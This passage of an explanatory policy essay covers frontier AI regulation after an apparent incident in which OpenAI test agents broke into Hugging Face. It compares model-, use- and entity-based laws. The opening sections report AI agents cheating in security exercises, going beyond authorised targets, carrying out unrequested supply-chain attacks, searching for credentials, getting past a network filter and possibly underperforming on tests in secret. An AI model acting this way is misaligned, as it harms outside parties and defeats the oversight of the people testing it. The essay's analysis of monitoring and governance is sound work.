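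Rule-breaking is also common across models. The Decoder reported that UK AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in security exercises, and that each cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs.

The other lesson is that the operators did a poor job, as an essay in Breakthrough Journal argued in November 2026. Its two authors have spent much of their careers on environmental debates and claim no expertise in AI. The essay points out that OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. The company then gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and a poorly secured sandbox, and switched off its standard safeguards. The essay compares such tests to flying a prototype aircraft to its limits. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and argues that the attention given to misalignment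 has diverted effort from the more obvious danger of people misusing AI.

Plenty of evidence supports this reading. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, one of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board, but the people who led the response to a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. The programmer Simon Willison found the British incident "entirely unsurprising" because the institute had provided internet access and turned off the classifiers.

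The *Breakthrough Journal* essay goes further and calls the concept of misalignment incoherent. It objects that people apply the word both to a model that obeys a request for a biological weapon and to one that hacks a website instead of solving a problem honestly. People do use the word loosely, but the first case is misuse and the second is an accident, and they are easy to tell apart. The essay also objects that humans don't agree on what an AI should want. That is a serious problem for some purposes, such as military ones, but it hardly arises here, because OpenAI wanted its agents to attack the program it had given them and they attacked another company.

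The two readings differ more about what to fix than about what happened. Changing a model's surroundings can make a large difference, as OpenAI's hundredfold reduction shows, and so can changing the model itself. Another test that OpenAI built after the incident gives a model a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none.

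The model's tendencies are also partly a result of engineering. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems for hidden files and test code became more common during a training run that contributed to its internal model, and that training then reinforced them. A better sandbox would contain this behaviour during a test, but it would not help much if a customer later gave the model internet access and real passwords to do its job. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

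### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and called it its most aligned model. OpenAI (2026) reported that the share of misaligned outcomes in its computer-use test fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with Astra. On 28 September, however, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unrequested *supply-chain attacks* in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks tamper with software that other people's systems rely on. The Next Web gave the attack rates as 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% for a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber classifiers off.

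| | OpenAI's computer-use test | UK AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Using a computer for a user's tasks | A simulated environment with targets outside the task's scope |
| What counts | A misaligned outcome | A completed supply-chain attack that nobody requested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 29.2% |

Both results can be right, because taking care with a customer's files is different from staying within limits during a security exercise, and training can improve one without improving the other.

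The British result also depends on whether a model is skilled enough to complete the attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, reports that success on Irregular's easy hacking challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra. Suppose that both models attempted an unrequested attack in 45% of runs and succeeded at those rates. They would complete attacks in about 6% and 28% of runs, close to what the institute found. The 45% is invented, so the close match proves nothing, but the example shows that the rate can rise more than fourfold without any change in how often a model tries. More frequent attempts could produce the same rise, so testers need to count attempts as well as completed attacks to tell the two causes apart.

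Astra's score of 0% in OpenAI's other test is harder to reconcile with the simulation, since both measure whether a model goes beyond an authorised target. One possible explanation is that OpenAI designed that test around the Hugging Face incident and also trained its models to stop safely when a task is impossible. Astra may have learned how to behave in that situation without learning to respect limits more generally.

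Good test results may also be less reliable than bad ones. According to Transformer, OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's system card, the safety report published with the model, that it would probably not catch the model secretly underperforming on a test. A model that can hide its abilities might also look better behaved than it is, which is a reason to doubt a reassuring score but not an attack that testers saw.

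One model can show less of one kind of misbehaviour than another model but more of a different kind, even in the same test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

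A single safety score would have to combine such results, and the total would depend on how much each kind of failure matters. Suppose an organisation gives a model 1,000 office tasks and ten security tasks, and bad outcomes occur at exactly the rates found in the two tests. The organisation should expect about 189 bad outcomes with GPT-5.6 Sol and about 37 with Astra. But if each office failure costs $100 and each attack costs $1 million, the expected cost is about $650,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.9 million with Astra. An accountancy firm that sets no security tasks should therefore prefer Astra, while a security company that runs its models without classifiers might prefer GPT-5.6 Sol.

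### Pauses before release

If a model can do damage during a test, a safety check just before release comes too late to prevent it. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. (*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) On 26 August OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while the company used smaller runs to check its safeguards and its models' behaviour.

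The company also now monitors the written reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules apply to the company's own experiments, even if no customer ever uses the model.

The new controls didn't stop every incident. In September OpenAI again paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India. Later that month the company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

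In his September essay, Amodei had proposed slowing capability improvements across the industry. His reasons were the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI (*recursive self-improvement*). He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models show these problems, so researchers could spend an extra year or two studying and reducing them.

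His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to check compliance.

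On 30 November Amodei published a sequel and announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's *pre-training*, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start from November to January to improve its protection of the weights and its work on alignment. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

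The six weeks are separate from Anthropic's delays to releases and internal use, although some news reports conflated them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei saying that the company had also postponed some launches because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. Anthropic had limited its staff's use of another frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It had therefore intervened at three different points, and only the delayed launches mainly concerned customers.

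*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Amodei writes that whether someone can misuse a model depends on its safeguards and how developers test them, while loss of control depends on how carefully developers train the model, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they will hold it back. He proposes a law that would make companies assess alignment, monitoring and security before they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as commercial release.

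He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model in research to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety and security research. If a company built a new frontier model every four months, 14 days would be about 12% of that cycle, while 60 to 90 days would be half to three-quarters of it. The wait would probably delay progress by less than that, because researchers could keep using the previous model. A 14-day wait is also small compared with the recent speedup in Anthropic's research. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly with AI's help.

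### Who should set the pace?

Some critics doubted that the companies would slow down at all. In September, TechRadar complained in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that none of the companies supporting the first essay had named a model it would delay. Anthropic answered that complaint for itself in its November announcement. Vice President Vance found it odd that AI companies were asking for regulation and suspected "a bit of a Trojan horse". His suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can more easily meet a rule that requires expensive testing.

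Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, so he objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and its share price rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss, though the rise doesn't prove that it was a marketing exercise.

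Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement instead of a waiting period.

Zvi Mowshowitz supported most of Amodei's proposals in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but doubted that they would have any force. He argued that a company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements and revealed very little, and that a test achieves nothing if nobody has to act on a bad result. Amodei does want regulators to be able to block training, which would meet the second objection if they used the power. Mowshowitz also thought that companies were giving embedded evaluators less access than they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.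 His deeper objection is that Amodei gives no reason for his claim that careful developers can build powerful AI safely, and that six more weeks of preparation will not be enough if that claim is wrong.

Amodei accepts that voluntary measures are not enough, because one careless company can put everyone at risk. His plan therefore depends on governments, and the first responses were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

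## 2025 to 2026: whether the law should name the model, the use or the company

Amodei's plan needs a law. By Curl and Rozenshtein's count, American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects including deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI systems. Every AI law needs a *trigger*, the fact that determines whom it applies to. Anyone who doesn't meet the trigger has no duties, however strict the law is. A model-based rule might apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, a use-based rule to anyone who uses AI to choose between job applicants, and an entity-based rule to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

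### The case for naming the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that laws on frontier AI should mainly cover the large companies that develop it. (This is the same Dean Ball who wrote about Kimi K3 after joining OpenAI, one of the companies such a law would cover.)

Their example of a model-based rule is SB 1047. The month Newsom vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. It did much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming, and improved further with more computing time per question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming but almost certainly used too little training computation for SB 1047 to cover it.

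Training computation is also getting harder to count. Training after the first, largest stage once used about 1% of the total, and by 2025 observers put it at 10% to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computation it uses to generate artificial training data, or count work twice when a training run crashes and restarts. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the training itself, 1.5 × 10^25 on work lost in crashes and 10^25 on artificial data. Counting only the training itself puts the total 20% below the American threshold of 10^26, while counting all three puts it 5% above, so two states with different definitions could disagree about whether the same model crosses the threshold.

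A law could instead apply to any model with a proven dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had given a similar warning about companies' own red teams. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

A rule about the company can cover dangers that have little to do with any one model. A spy might steal a training method that lets a rival state build its own powerful models, or a badly vetted employee might sabotage the company's security systems. A developer might also own a skilled agent that lacks knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model that has it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

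Ball and Ramakrishnan have different objections to use-based rules. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can't detect or correct this, and they may be the ones it deceives. Use-based rules would also require lawmakers to predict the important uses of a technology that keeps gaining new ones.

They add that use-based rules can be more burdensome than rules for developers. Their example is Texas' HB 1709, a 2025 bill that would have required written risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill also counted small choices leading up to a decision as decisions. If a firm advertised a job on social media, an algorithm would choose who saw the ad, so the firm might have had to write an assessment before posting it.

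That is a good objection to HB 1709, but a narrower law could avoid it by covering only software that ranks or rejects applicants. The example is also slightly unfair, because Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business placing the advertisement, and they themselves say the bill exempted small businesses that only used AI.

### A billion-dollar trigger

Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much this year, so it would exempt start-ups. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. The list of such firms changes more slowly than the list of the best models, and legislators can follow it without understanding how training works.

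Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drugmaker, because it keeps changing its models and the systems around them. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because little that its maker does after it leaves the factory is likely to make it more dangerous. They supervise the bank itself, since it can make a safe account risky overnight by managing its money badly.

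Under a model-based rule, a developer might have to publish a safety report for every "new model". But the developer may adjust a model's weights every few weeks, connect the model to new tools or combine it with another model, and somebody has to decide which of these changes make it a new model. A company-based rule could require the developer to report at regular intervals on any major new capability, and to give notice before any decision likely to increase the danger substantially.

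Whether a law names the model, the use or the company doesn't determine how strict it is. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe requirements ranging from publishing safety information to licensing and constant inspection like that of nuclear power stations. They don't choose among these, and suggest that they might disagree with each other about how strict the law should be.

A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting into two firms that spend $600 million each. Banking and labour law already deal with this by adding together businesses under common control. Evasion would also be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

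Ball and Ramakrishnan have a much weaker answer for dangerous models from companies below the threshold. They concede that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons, and that they have no very good proposal for regulating such models. They favour spending heavily on defences, because restricting who may possess the models would threaten personal liberty and might not work. Open-weight models were only about four months behind closed ones in 2026, so the lack of a good proposal could matter within a few years.

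They leave much else to other laws. Their proposal doesn't cover specialised software for tasks such as processing insurance claims or recognising faces. They accept that some harmful uses of AI may need new laws, though identity fraud and sexual images of children are already crimes.

### If nobody can contain development

In February 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published an article arguing that the law should regulate the use of AI instead of the models, with an exception for dual-use hazards. If that exception includes help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, it covers much of what supporters of model-based rules were worried about in 2023. The two sides would then disagree mostly about where the exception ends.

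Steven Koonin of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, makes a broader argument in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He accepts that a country can regulate how its hospitals, banks and employers use AI, but gives three reasons for thinking that no country can stop the world from developing more capable systems.

Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant by satellite, but a data centre that trains a model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy the finished weights in seconds. Governments also break agreements that start to hurt their interests, and a country that accepted limits on AI could fall behind militarily. Finally, people have much more to lose from restraint than they did with nuclear weapons, because the same research produces better cancer diagnosis and new drugs.

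The argument about detection is weaker for the largest models than Koonin suggests. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters trained on rented computers. By a common rule of thumb, training it on 15 trillion fragments of text would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, or one-sixteenth of the American threshold. Training on that scale may well go unnoticed on a rented cluster, but the largest training runs are easier to watch, as Toner argued.

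Koonin's other two reasons concern agreements between countries and are weaker arguments against a law that covers American companies. He says domestic oversight can create transparency and accountability, though it can't limit what the rest of the world builds. A state could therefore require a company to secure its tests and report break-ins without expecting to slow China down. His warning applies more directly to Amodei's proposal for an international slowdown.

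### Testing models like aircraft

In June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He had previously supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices and incidents, because nobody yet knew which dangers to regulate. He thought Mythos Preview's hacking skill had ended that uncertainty. He now wanted mandatory tests by a qualified third party for models above a compute threshold, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release only if one of these four risks was unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism.

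The comparison helps answer Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how people used a model. An airliner has to be structurally sound whether it carries tourists or freight, and its passengers can't check the wings. Likewise, a customer can't test whether a model will try to escape its controls.

Aircraft have a much narrower job than AI models, though. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that a regulator relying on tests would have to anticipate every harmful task, every setting a model might work in and every tool it might use, including tools that don't exist yet. It called for a "safety management system", meaning continuous evaluation in real use instead of one-time certification.

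American aviation regulators certify the design of an aircraft, license the airline that flies it, and set rules for individual flights. These are roughly a product rule, a company rule and a use rule. Large airlines must also run safety management systems. The comparison therefore gives little reason to base an AI law on the model, the use or the company alone.

Amodei's June proposal would have let the government block only the deployment of a model, so it would not have covered the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack a month later. His November essay proposed covering internal models too.

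### Starting from the harm

An October 2026 proposal by a legal scholar, republished in Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, would start by listing the interests the law should protect, such as privacy, autonomy, equality and safety. Lawmakers would then give duties to whichever companies and people can threaten those interests, and rights to the people harmed.

One of the cases behind the proposal shows what the other approaches can miss. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.ai, which runs a role-playing chatbot, after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of the chatbot, died by suicide. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. No criminal was involved, and companion chatbots don't need frontier models and fall outside traditional high-risk sectors such as banking. Under a law based on autonomy, the test would be whether a product encourages unhealthy dependence,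 whatever the size of its model.

Starting from the harm helps lawmakers decide what a law is for, but they still have to decide what triggers its requirements. Suppose a state bans manipulation by AI systems. It must then decide whether the developer, the app maker or both have to test for it, and whether they must do so before anyone is hurt. If the law leaves these questions to the courts, they will be settled only after someone has been hurt. That may be acceptable where money can compensate the victim and others can learn from the case, but it works poorly for a harm as large as a pandemic.

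### What the states enacted

California's SB 53, a 2025 law by the senator who wrote SB 1047, bases developers' duties on both the model and the company. Under the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, a *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later rounds of training. A *large frontier developer* must also have annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. Large frontier developers have extra duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

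The revenue test matters more as training gets cheaper. JD Supra cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. Without a revenue test, a law meant for a handful of companies could cover dozens within a few years. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested a similar combination of company and compute tests as a sensible step towards a fully entity-based law, although it keeps the problem of counting training operations.

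A revenue threshold can also miss dangerous models, because a laboratory could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on one and still count as small if it hadn't sold anything yet.

Amodei describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency laws of the same kind. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (April 2026). All three laws leave the decision to release a model with its developer, so none does what Amodei was asking for by June.

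Colorado's 2024 Act regulated uses of AI. It required developers of high-risk AI systems, and the businesses using them, to take reasonable care against discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The state replaced the Act in May 2026, before it took effect. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses. Two of the most prominent attempts to regulate use were therefore replaced or postponed before businesses had to comply, although supporters often present this approach as lighter and more practical. Laws requiring a few very large companies to publish safety plans had fewer early difficulties.

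### Congress divides models from uses

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It used the distinction between models and uses to divide authority between the federal government and the states. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws on AI models for three years but preserve state laws on using AI. The draft would also double the fines for mail, wire and bank fraud when the criminal used AI.

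Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported objections to the bill from unions, consumer groups and a commission of House Democrats. Rules about models are also hard to separate from rules about uses. The bill would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. That is a rule about building models, but a musician might want the summary to find out whether a company had used her songs.

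The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills. On 23 July they introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Training computation determines which companies the Act covers, and company size determines how much they must do. The duties below come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
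|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a safety report when releasing a new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also publish and follow a risk plan; pay for a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
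| Very large | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to unredacted records |

The spending test covers some laboratories that spend heavily but have little revenue. The June draft had covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Times. Under the new bill, a laboratory with $60 million in sales and $2 billion in spending over three years would count as large, but one with the same spending and $40 million in sales would not. The spending test is also easier to meet than Ball and Ramakrishnan's, because $1 billion over three years averages only about $333 million a year.

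But the bill keeps part of the problem they wanted to remove, because a large developer's risk plan has to cover only its *frontier* models. If the company trains a very good small model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the plan doesn't have to mention it, even though the bill already covers the company because of a larger model.

Officials could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, although Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering the compute threshold as training methods improved. Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model below that threshold.

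### What counts as safe enough

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, certain crimes by a model with no meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition covers misuse and accidents but not biased hiring or ordinary fraud.

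Outside verifiers would check whether a company has reduced such risks to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is weak for very useful models. Suppose that each year a model brings $10 billion in benefits and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $500 million, so the model passes. A $10 million safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would save $250 million a year on average, but on a literal reading the model passes without it. A better test would also require the company to take every precaution worth more than it costs.

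The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an *imminent* catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The June export order gave Anthropic none of these protections and included no details of the security concern.

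Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill but wanted it to let the government make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The Hugging Face break-in supports Fathom's position. OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board in late May, when a small correction might have been enough and nobody could have shown that a billion-dollar disaster was near.

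### The power to switch a system off

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that companies would have to keep the technical ability to restrict users, block suspicious accounts, reduce a system's computing power, disable one of its capabilities or shut it down. In an emergency, the Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, starting with the mildest one that fits the danger. The company would carry out the order, and the government would have no switch of its own.

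Under the bill, an emergency could begin when a system sabotages a shutdown, hides its actions from monitoring or pursues a goal its developer never intended. It could also begin when unintended behaviour causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The Straits Times' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers* reported that the bill describes a loss-of-control scenario as a risky action the developer did not intend. The bill is therefore mainly about accidents, although blocking an account is a more natural response to a criminal than to an accident.

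Lieu's bill covers a system only if developing it took computing worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The bill might therefore not cover the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never offered that model to anyone. Lieu was responding to that attack, but his bill decides partly by sales whether a system is dangerous enough to need a switch.

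An official also can't order a company to stop a system that the company doesn't know is misbehaving, and OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. The ability to cut off thousands of agents quickly would still have been useful once someone raised the alarm, and a company has reason to build it even if no official ever orders a shutdown.

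In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that officials could use the bill to stop an intrusion quickly. He feared that companies would meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. That could happen, but the fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, would not stop a company from doing more. Thierer also said the system had done what it was told to do. The later investigation contradicts this, because OpenAI had told its agents to attack a test program, not another company.

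The FRONTIER Act would make Commerce Department orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security an overlapping power, so Congress would need to reconcile the two bills.

Neither would help until Congress acted. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the FRONTIER Act was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the pieces of the original draft could be combined in time for a floor vote in December. If a bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors must start again.

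### Britain after the attack on a ministry

Britain tests frontier models through its AI Security Institute, but in late November 2026 it had no law governing them. That month, an attack forced its work and pensions ministry offline. The attackers had apparently used AI, according to Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm".

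His remark treats the technology itself as the source of danger, which is the starting point for rules about models. The argument for such rules is that British law already forbids breaking into a ministry's computers, and the attackers did it anyway. Restricting what their model could do might have made the attack harder, but only if its developer had to obey British rules and kept control of the weights. If they used a downloaded model, better security at the ministry would have helped more than a British testing law.

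### Four cases under three rules

Simplified versions of the three rules show how they differ. The model-based rule requires safety tests before the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The use-based rule requires businesses to check AI used in important decisions about people, and punishes crimes committed with AI. The entity-based rule requires any company spending over $1 billion a year on AI development to manage severe risks in all its work, including internal tests, and to report serious incidents.

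| Case | Model-based rule | Use-based rule | Entity-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal commits fraud with a small open-weight model | Misses it, because the model is below the line | Reaches the criminal after the fraud; costs fall on police and courts | Usually misses it, because the developer is too small or the harm isn't severe enough |
| A novice asks a frontier service for help with a pathogen | Reaches the developer before release; costs also fall on biologists whose questions the model refuses | Reaches the novice during or after an attempt, if police find out | Reaches the developer before release and while the novice is using the service; biologists bear some of the cost |
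| An employer uses biased hiring software | Misses the bias, even if the software runs on a frontier model | Reaches the employer and software vendor before use and after complaints; costs fall on many ordinary firms | Misses it, unless the law goes beyond severe risks |
| An agent breaks into another company during an internal test | Misses it, because there is no release | Reaches it only afterwards, if someone broke a criminal law or was careless | Reaches the developer before the test and again when it must report; costs fall on the developer |

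Even the rule that applies to fraud is weak. Suppose a fraudster makes $10,000 from each victim, police catch him once in every 100 frauds, and the fine is $50,000. The average fine per fraud is $500. Doubling the fine for using AI, as the June draft proposed, raises the average to $1,000, so he still makes $9,000 per fraud. A bank's fraud filter would probably prevent more fraud.

In the pathogen case, the model-based and entity-based rules both apply to the developer before release. The entity-based rule has an advantage after release because it can require the company to watch for a suspicious series of questions from one account. A model-based law could require this too, but it would then be partly a rule about how the company runs its service.

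Only the use-based rule helps with hiring, and it spreads the work across many employers. If 100,000 employers each spend 20 hours on an assessment, they spend two million hours, or about 1,000 years of one person's work. Ten frontier developers with 50 compliance staff each would do half as much work in a year. But those 500 people would do nothing for an applicant whom biased software had rejected, so the smaller workload is no reason to choose the entity-based rule for hiring. Employers would have less work if each software vendor tested its product once for all its customers and employers checked only how they use the results.

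The entity-based rule works most clearly for the internal test, because it could require secure sandboxes and monitoring before the first agent starts work. A model-based rule could do the same if it applied from the start of training, as Amodei proposed in November. But it would then have to specify how to classify a model that is still changing, a question Ball and Ramakrishnan raised.

Suppose instead that the novice in the pathogen case waits a year, and by then a company spending $100 million a year has published the weights of an equally capable model, trained with fewer than 10^26 operations thanks to better methods. Neither the model-based rule nor the entity-based rule would apply. The use-based rule would still forbid the attack, but no developer would be monitoring the novice's account and able to warn the police.
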